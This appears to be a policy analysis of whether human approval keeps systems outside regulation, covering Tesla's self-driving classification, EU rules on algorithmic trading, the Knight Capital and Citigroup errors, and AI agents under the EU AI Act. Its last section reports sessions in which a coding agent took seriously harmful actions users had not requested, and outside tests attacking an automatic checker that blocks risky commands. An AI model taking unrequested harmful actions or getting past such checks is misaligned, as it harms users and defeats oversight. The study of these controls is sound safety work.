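The classification immediately limited what the public could find out. Tesla held a Californian testing permit by 2017, and permit holders report how often their self-driving systems disengage. According to The Deep Dive, Tesla reported no disengagements for 2020 because, it said, none of its cars had driven "in autonomous mode" on the state's public roads. Yet by March 2021 the City Streets pilot had 824 cars, most of them driven by employees, and had covered more than 153,000 miles across the country. Tesla told the DMV on the call that it tracked each time the feature failed or someone switched it off, and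 Moore called these events "disengagements". The state publishes this kind of data about autonomous cars, but Tesla had no duty to report it.

In January 2022 the DMV said it was reconsidering how it regulated Tesla's self-driving test, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of other experts (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022, *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test*). If the state had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control (Claims Journal, 2022, *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test*). Nearly four years later, the DMV still described the cars as unable to operate autonomously.

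Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and competes with Tesla, has called the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, takes this as a comment on Tesla's strategy. As a competitor, Waymo has an obvious interest in criticising that strategy. But if Tesla is following it, a test based on the manufacturer's intentions has a serious gap, because a manufacturer can honestly intend a feature as driver assistance this year while developing it into next year's driverless car.

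### The case over the names

California had more success with advertising law. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, arguing that the marketing was misleading because the cars could not drive themselves.

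Tesla answered that the DMV had known about one name since 2014 and the other since 2016. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using deliberate ambiguity to mislead consumers.

The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing,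 so neither suspension took effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

The DMV agreed with Tesla that the cars needed a supervising driver, and it won this case because suggesting otherwise to buyers was misleading. A company that relies on a supervising driver to stay outside the permit rules therefore risks liability under advertising law if it tells customers the driver isn't needed.

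But the remedy came more than four years after the advertisements began, and it changed only a name and some marketing. Clearer names may make drivers more careful, but they don't give the public any data on disengagements, and Tesla still needs no permit for a feature that a customer supervises.

### A third of the fault

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

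McGee had failed to supervise the car. He settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury set compensation at $129 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla owes in full.

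Tesla blames the driver alone. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, it said he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal, in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), expected Tesla to appeal.

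The jury treated McGee as the driver and gave him most of the blame, but it also gave some to the manufacturer. That is a more sensible result than an all-or-nothing trigger allows, since a driver can be careless and a company can also have encouraged the carelessness. It is only one verdict, though, and other cases may turn out differently. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

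### Thirty seconds before the crash

By contrast, in June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems or more automated ones. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue date.

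A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. It also counts if someone tried to switch the system on during that period, even if the car rejected the attempt. At McGee's speed, a car covers about 830 metres in 30 seconds, so the manufacturer still has to report the crash if the system hands over control 50 metres before an obstacle or an alarmed driver grabs the wheel.

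The order would also have defeated Uber's argument. It classifies a prototype by how the developer intends the finished system to work, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". A robotaxi company therefore can't make its car a level 2 vehicle by putting an employee in the front seat. Advice from staff in a remote office shouldn't change the classification either, as long as the car's hardware and software can do all the driving.

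The level still affects how much a manufacturer has to report.

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, of more than 1,000 dollars | No report | Report by the middle of the following month |

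A company still gains something from a level 2 classification, but can't use it to keep a death out of the federal records. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The public sees less than NHTSA does. A manufacturer may ask the agency to keep confidential some of the most useful details for working out what went wrong: the name or version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths, found in redacted filings. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similarly redacted report about a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed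 a man.

Tesla's data listed that car's driver assistance as engaged. Under the 30-second rule, that label doesn't show that the software was steering at impact, let alone that it caused the crash, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to check.

The order also depends on manufacturers reporting promptly. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late reports from Tesla. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

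### Can drivers supervise a system this good?

The level 2 exemption assumes that the driver can notice a mistake and correct it in time. Two federal investigations of FSD are testing that assumption.

One NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations in a fleet of about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, most commonly involving cars that went through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some cars had apparently stopped at the red light and then driven on. A driver whose car is waiting properly at a light has little reason to keep her foot over the brake. The agency is asking whether unexpected manoeuvres like these "forestall the driver's supervision".

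The other investigation is about glare, fog and dust. NHTSA opened it in 2024 and upgraded it in 2026 to an engineering analysis, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and then to warn the driver.

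Neither investigation has established a defect. Crash reports leave out the times when a driver stepped in successfully, so they can't show how often supervision fails. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove in each mode, which would at least make it possible to calculate a crash rate.

Supervision may also get worse as the software gets better, because drivers who rarely have to correct it are less likely to stay alert. If a feature makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to correct it about once a month and will probably stay alert. If the manufacturer improves it to one mistake every 100,000 miles, the same driver has to correct it about once every eight years.

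She could still be safer overall with the better system. If she missed half of its mistakes, she would have a dangerous failure about once in 17 years, compared with about once in eight years if she missed 1 percent of the worse system's mistakes. But each time, the law would treat her as the driver who should have been watching, even though her supervision would by then be close to nominal sign-off.

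### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Tesla now also runs services in which it can't claim that a customer is supervising the car. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a car with no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

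Tesla went through a permit process in Nevada, and the state's transportation authority approved it in August to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, with up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the first year. Waymo and Aviari may each run up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

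Tesla uses the Model Y in its Robotaxi fleet and also sells it to the public with supervised FSD, so the same model can be a level 2 car when a customer owns it and an automated vehicle in the taxi fleet. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the taxis' software as an automated driving system, the term for levels 3 to 5. If a customer's Model Y sped in a school zone under FSD, the customer would be responsible.

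### Would stricter rules delay useful technology?

A supervising driver has very different effects under the rules that Uber and Tesla have faced.

| Rule | Does a supervising driver keep the company outside it? |
|---|---|
| California's permit | Yes, if the company designed the feature for supervision, but not if it is testing a driverless car |
| Federal crash reporting | No, though less serious level 2 crashes need no report |
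| California's advertising law | No, and the need for a driver is what made Tesla's claims misleading |
| Liability in the Florida case | Only in part, since the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault |

Companies argue that a stricter rule would lead to more deaths. Levandowski said in 2016 that traffic accidents killed 1.3 million people a year and that testing on public roads was essential to improving the technology. Tesla said that the Florida verdict would "set back automotive safety". The argument has some force against requiring a permit for every level 2 feature, because lane keeping and adaptive cruise control are in millions of ordinary cars, and a regulator that had to approve each update could delay improvements that prevent crashes.

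It is less persuasive against permits for driverless cars, which may have slowed Uber and Waymo down but didn't keep them off the road. Uber refused to apply for one, then decided to within three months, and in August 2026 Waymo won approval to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

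The argument hardly applies to reporting requirements, because a manufacturer can release a feature first and report its crashes afterwards. California could require disengagement data for any system that steers and brakes on city streets, whatever its level. Tesla would then have had to publish figures it was already collecting, but it could have improved its software without waiting for permission. Requiring a permit once those figures reached a set level would be a worse idea, because a company could avoid needing one by leaving its software just unreliable enough to need a driver.

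## When is a trade algorithmic?

Traders who want to sell a large number of shares usually have software sell them in small portions, because a sudden large sale pushes the price down. The trader decides to sell, but the software sets the timing, size and often the price of each portion. EU law treats this as algorithmic trading, even if the trader approves every portion. A trader's supervision therefore does much less to keep a bank outside these rules than a driver's supervision has done to keep Tesla's customer cars outside California's permit rules.

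Under Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and trading venues, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, quotes this definition in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020).

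The definition leaves out systems that a firm uses only to

- route orders to one or more trading venues,
- process orders without determining any trading parameters,
- confirm orders, or
- process transactions after execution.

Software that merely tells a trader about an investment opportunity is also outside, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic.

A firm whose trading meets the definition must notify regulators, give them information about its algorithms on request, test its systems and set limits that block mistaken orders. It doesn't need a licence solely because it trades algorithmically.

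### One parameter is enough

This is a function test, because it depends on which tasks the software performs. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, ESMA explains that the software need only determine one parameter other than where to send the order. ESMA counts any computerised set of rules that determines a parameter by itself, so a simple timer could qualify as easily as a neural network.

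Algorithmic trading is defined as involving "limited or no human intervention". In ESMA's view, human intervention takes a trade outside the definition only if people determine all of the individual parameters. ESMA notes that many firms require a trader to authorise orders before submission, and that some may therefore argue that their trading isn't algorithmic. It rejects this argument because the trader's approval doesn't change the fact that an algorithm determined part of the order.

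A binding EU regulation, Delegated Regulation 2017/565, supports ESMA. Under its Article 18, human intervention counts as limited or absent whenever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. The regulation thus defines the phrase by what the machine does, although the wording seems to be about the person. One could object that this leaves the phrase with almost no effect, since a trader who carefully checks each order and rejects a third of them doesn't seem to intervene in a "limited" way in the ordinary sense.

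ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a "nonbinding convergence tool" for national regulators, so a court could read the directive differently.

### A trader, a share and an hour

Suppose a trader decides at ten o'clock to buy 60,000 shares in a carmaker by eleven. Her software divides the purchase into 120 orders, averaging 500 shares each. It sends more of them when the market is busy and sets a maximum price for each one.

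The trader chose the share, the total and the deadline, which are arguably the most important decisions. But the software determined the timing, price and quantity of each order, so the trade is algorithmic. ESMA confirmed this in a published answer in 2022. The Trade reported that the answer covered tools that split orders before execution or automatically redirect unexecuted portions to other venues.

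| How she buys the shares | Is it algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| The software sends the 120 orders while she watches | Yes |
| She approves each of the 120 orders before it goes out | Yes |
| She checks each order carefully and sometimes changes the price | Yes, because the software still determines the timing and quantity |
| She types in 12 orders of 5,000 shares at times and prices she chooses, and a simple router sends them to an exchange | No |
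| She does the same, but the router moves unfilled shares between exchanges as prices change | Yes |
| Software suggests the carmaker's shares, and she decides everything about the orders and enters them herself | No |

Under California's privacy rules, a decision doesn't count as automated if a person reviews it carefully. How carefully a trader reviews an order makes no difference to whether the trade is algorithmic, so a regulator only has to find out which parts of the order the software filled in, not how long the trader looked at her screen.

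The last row of the table is weak when a trader simply copies the software's recommendation. If the software recommends buying 5,000 shares at 20 euros right now and the trader enters exactly that order, she has formally determined every parameter, but in substance the software has. ESMA exempts software that only informs a trader because such software doesn't determine any parameters, and that reason hardly applies here. The briefing doesn't cover this case, so a firm could try to describe its algorithm as advice.

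The method would be slow. To copy 120 orders in an hour, she would have to enter one every 30 seconds. It might suit a fund that makes a few large trades a day, but a firm that makes its money from speed could not stay in business using it.

### What firms dislike about it

Lawyers have mostly objected to the breadth of ESMA's reading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* warns that it could cover seemingly basic order processing, even if a person must authorise the order. That is true, but the breadth follows from the purpose of the rules, since a simple slicing tool with a faulty loop can flood an exchange with orders just as a sophisticated one can.

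CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* raises two narrower problems. ESMA suggests that if one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with the rules. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice. ESMA also concludes that most firms authorised to trade with their own money are probably engaged in algorithmic trading. CMS thinks this is an exaggeration, because many investment managers have no direct connection to a trading venue.

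A firm also gains less by staying outside the definition than a lender gains by escaping Article 22. ESMA expects even firms that don't use algorithms to prevent mistaken orders, for example with price limits and maximum order values, because general risk-management rules require it. These firms do avoid the more detailed duties on testing and pre-trade controls.

### Two messages a second

MiFID II has a stricter category within algorithmic trading, called high-frequency trading. A firm belongs in it if it uses infrastructure meant to minimise delays, such as a computer placed next to the exchange's own, its system determines orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders", and it sends orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate.

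Under Article 19 of the delegated regulation, a firm's message rate is high if it sends on average at least two messages per second in any single instrument on a trading venue, or at least four per second across all instruments on the venue. Britain has kept the same thresholds in its version of *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*.

If an exchange is open for eight and a half hours, or 30,600 seconds, the limit of two messages per second in any one share equals 61,200 messages a day, and the limit of four per second across all shares equals 122,400. A firm that sent 40,000 messages in each of three shares would stay below both limits, averaging 1.3 per second in each share and 3.9 overall.

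An average also hides bursts. A firm could send 60,000 messages about one share in ten minutes, or 100 per second, and then stop for the day. Its daily average would be 1.96 per second, just under the limit, even though such a burst is more likely to disturb a market than a steady two messages per second.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, pointed out other uncertainties in its answers on ESMA's *Reply form for the Consultation Paper on the Algorithim Trading* (2021). The text doesn't specify the period over which a firm must calculate the average, so a firm that exceeds the limit on one day can't tell whether it is now a high-frequency trader. AFME also believed that firms should count each venue separately. If so, the firm with three shares could trade three more on another exchange and stay below the limits on both.

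According to ESMA (2021), when firms test whether their trading is high-frequency, they count only messages that concern instruments with a liquid market and are sent to trade on their own account. The same software can therefore count as high-frequency when a bank trades for itself but not when it trades for a client.

In principle, a firm could also leave the category by having a person approve each order, since this definition refers to human intervention in individual orders. At two messages per second, that person would have half a second for each, less than half the time Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

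There seems to be little reason to go to this trouble. A high-frequency firm has to keep additional records and can't use certain exemptions from authorisation. But ESMA found that no firm had needed authorisation solely because of high-frequency trading, as such firms generally needed it anyway for their direct access to trading venues. AFME said its members did not object to the record-keeping. It worried mainly that future laws might impose heavier duties on firms with the label.

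Critics of the industry also thought the category was too wide, for the opposite reason. SOMO's *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading* claimed, without explaining the figure, that it covered over 90 percent of financial traders and that this made strict rules for the fastest ones unlikely. In ESMA's data for 2018 and 2019, high-frequency trading made up about 60 percent of share trading volume, which is a different measure but still a lot for a special category. ESMA left the definition unchanged after a consultation in which about half of the respondents were broadly satisfied with it and the others wanted contradictory changes.

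### The United States: limits on every order

The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, also tried to define algorithmic trading. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, would have covered orders in which a computer determined details such as timing, price or quantity. It would have exempted an order if a person entered every parameter by hand and software had no further discretion. Clicking "approve" on an order would therefore not have been enough to exempt it, which is close to ESMA's position.

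The proposal would also have required some trading firms to register and to let officials inspect their source code, which the industry strongly opposed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three general principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. The principles apply regardless of how much of an order a person determined, but exchanges must work out which precautions are reasonable.

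For shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had a more specific rule since 2010, the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Its aim, as quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*, is that brokers "appropriately control the risks associated with market access". The rule requires automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake.

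The rule covers orders typed by a person as well as those generated by software, so a broker can't avoid the checks by adding a human approver, and nobody has to decide whether a trade was algorithmic.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large American broker. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new code caused Knight's order system to send millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small orders from retail customers. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, these orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, within 45 minutes.

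Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013), and the SEC's $12 million fine was less than 3 percent of that loss.

The system averaged about 1,500 trades per second, too many for anyone to confirm individually. Staff did have a chance to prevent the disaster before the market opened, when Knight's computers sent them emails that mentioned the order system and identified an error. Nobody acted on the emails that day, though Knight had not designed them as alerts.

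The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market. It suggested a control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The mismatch would have been easy to detect, since 212 customer orders had turned into millions. Knight had limits on its total financial exposure, but they couldn't stop orders that exceeded them.

Knight's failed system was officially a router. The American rule applied regardless of what Knight called its software, but in Europe a firm in its position might have claimed the exemption for systems that only route orders. That claim should fail under ESMA's reading, because software that turns one order into thousands determines more than where orders go. Still, the firm could have called its system a router for years before anyone examined the claim.

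### 711 warnings in London

At Knight the machine made the mistake. At Citigroup's London trading business a person made it, and was then asked to confirm it.

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader in Britain wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes what followed.

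At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. The trader overrode every warning that a person could override, without noticing the mistake.

Another window, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the total value of the orders still in the basket, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the basket went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day.

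Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup's staff asked colleagues and checked the newswires to find out why prices were moving. At 9:10 the trader cancelled the remaining orders. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

The automatic limits worked much better than the two confirmation windows.

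| Safeguard | What it stopped |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocks that the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| The window with 711 warnings, as a prompt to the trader | Nothing |
| The "Final Trade Confirmation" window | Nothing |
| Automatic checks in the trading system before execution | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during execution | Orders worth $163 billion |
| The trader, who noticed the error and cancelled | The rest, except for the shares already sold |

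Automatic limits therefore blocked or suspended about 94 percent of the basket. The final window was arguably a fair test of human confirmation, because it showed a single figure over 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader had the authority to stop the sale and presumably knew what $196 billion meant. But someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings, most of which probably look routine, may no longer read the next window.

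Other people did no better. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts. A separate risk team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

However, staff at Citigroup had chosen the automatic limits, some of them poorly. The system blocked sales of more than $2 billion of any single stock, a limit the bank later cut to $250 million. It had no limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Staff had also loosened a control because markets were volatile early in the pandemic, and had not since checked whether the new level worked. It was a person who recognised the mistake, after about 15 minutes.

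The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises the warnings because traders could click through them "with ease". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms. It had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. That year, an exchange rejected an order for exceeding its size limit, and staff split it in two by hand. Only one part reached the market in time, the matching sale didn't, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

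The PRA fined Citigroup £33.88 million and the FCA fined it about £27.77 million. The Bank of England gives the total as £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30 percent discount for settling.

Among other things, the PRA found that Citigroup had breached the PRA's rules on algorithmic trading. The PRA had never enforced those rules before, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. It applied them even though a trader had chosen the basket, typed in its size and confirmed it. Citigroup settled, so no tribunal had to consider whether the trader's involvement made a difference.

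ESMA's briefing now gives advice that closely fits this case. A limit that a trader can override doesn't count as a "hard block", and traders must not be able to get around a hard block by slicing the order. Firms should apply their limits to the original order as well as to each slice, because thousands of individually harmless slices can add up to a disastrous sale. If a trader can dismiss a warning, ESMA recommends that doing so take some effort, such as retyping the order details. A trader who had to retype "$196 billion" would have been more likely to notice the problem.

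### Have firms tried to avoid the definition?

The evidence is mostly indirect. ESMA writes that some firms "may" argue that a trader's authorisation takes them outside the definition, but names no firm that has. It also warns that without a common understanding of what an algorithm is, firms may report too few.

Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* goes further and claims that the briefing removes room for interpretation that firms "have historically relied on". Deloitte advises banks on algorithmic trading and probably knows how they have classified their systems. It also sells help with reclassifying them, so it has an interest in making the change look large.

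Some firms may be under-reporting their algorithmic trading to regulators. In figures ESMA published in 2021, typically between 42 and 60 percent of the members of the largest trading venues had reported algorithmic trading, while on some regional exchanges less than 10 percent had. In 2026 ESMA wrote that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". Growth since the earlier figures may explain some of the difference, and some members of small exchanges may really trade by hand. But some firms may also have classified their slicing tools as ordinary office software.

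Firms can also stay outside the detailed rules, without having a human approve their trades, by trading away from exchanges and similar venues. ESMA interprets the duties as applying only to trading on venues, so a bank whose software quotes prices directly to clients can fall outside them. In 2021 ESMA proposed extending some of the duties to banks that do this systematically with algorithms. Most of the banks and brokers that responded opposed the proposal, arguing that a bad quote would harm only the firm that made it.

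Regulators have a better chance of detecting avoidance in trading than in lending or hiring, because trading venues receive every order electronically. Regulators could look for venue members that have reported no algorithms but send orders faster than anyone can type. They would still miss a trader who copies a program's suggestions into an order form by hand.

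## How do present rules treat AI agents that ask for approval?

An AI agent can decide most of the steps in a task and then ask its user to approve one of them, whereas a trading algorithm fills in a few fields of an order. Governments have mostly written non-binding guidance specifically for agents. The binding law that applies to agents comes mainly from rules on AI systems, large models and electronic contracts.

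### What happens between two clicks

Agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps to reach a goal set by a user, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A language model reads the user's instructions and drafts a plan. It then calls a tool, such as a browser or a database, reads the result and chooses the next action. It repeats this cycle until it finishes or reaches an action that requires permission.

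Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder printer paper. The agent looks at forty shops, drops those with slow delivery, chooses recycled paper and fills in an order form. Then it shows her an approval prompt that reads "Buy 40 boxes for 920 dollars?" She can judge the quantity and the price, but she can't see which shops the agent dropped or that approving the order also signs her up for monthly deliveries.

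In programming, one click can also approve much of what happens afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for approval before running commands or modifying files. This was the default until August 2026. Approving a one-line command can run a 200-line script, and a user who clicks "don't ask again" approves commands that the agent hasn't written yet.

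### How people answer the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone shows little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also paid for an experiment that was in effect a planted-error test.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker, which blocks risky actions without asking the user, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The published overlap implies that 110 commands got past both.

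The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a developer at her own company might check more carefully. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its checker, so it had a reason to present them favourably. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked, and a checker that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Still, the testers did so badly that the prompts could work well elsewhere only if these testers were very unusual.

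A second, weaker comparison looked at real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic checker. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users had also chosen their own settings, so people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

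When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single command. Some will have wanted a different design, so the rate doesn't measure how well users spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share passed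 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Growing trust may explain the increase, but so may the default settings, since users who dislike the prompts need time to learn how to turn them off.

All these figures come from one company and concern one programming tool, whose users know more about software than most people who will use agents. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, but the firms attacked the automatic checker and did not study how users respond to approval prompts.

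On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If a law had applied only to actions that no person approved, the change would have brought many users under it, even though Anthropic's evidence suggests it also made them safer.

### The EU AI Act looks at purpose first

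The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its general definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". An agent that asks before every step has less autonomy than one that never asks, but it still has some, so asking for approval doesn't take it outside the Act.

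Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, conclude that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because adding a person doesn't change what a system is for. The invented lender's scoring software would therefore be high-risk with or without its "confirm" button. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the law blog Data Protection Report, also finds no exemption for systems with a human in the loop.

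Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), whether Annex III of the AI Act covers a system depends on the system's function and, in part, on intention. This makes it much harder to avoid Annex III than Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person click to approve. The guidelines are only a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

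### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, is never exempt.

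Under the European Commission's draft, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person reading them would do more than that. A tool that tells an official which laws apply to a benefits claim may count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome does not, even if the official makes the decision.

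Human involvement can therefore count only as evidence that the machine's task is small. The draft guidelines rule out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The lender can't use the exception anyway, because scoring applicants is profiling.

The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, a weakness also found in New York City's hiring law. But the provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The database would give European inspectors a list of providers that claimed the exception, which New York's inspectors lack. An authority can also ask for the provider's reasons and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

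Agents could also try to split a decision into parts that each look harmless. One agent could collect documents, another could summarise them and a third could put the summaries in order, with a person approving each handover. The draft guidelines treat such an arrangement as a single system if its parts together serve a high-risk purpose. This prevents a gap like the one between SCHUFA and its banks, at least where one provider configured the parts to work together.

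The draft may even go too far. One paragraph denies the exception to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would deny it even to a module that only removes duplicate files. Another paragraph keeps the exception for parts that are separable and don't feed into the decision. The second paragraph fits the purpose of the Act better, and the Commission should make the first consistent with it.

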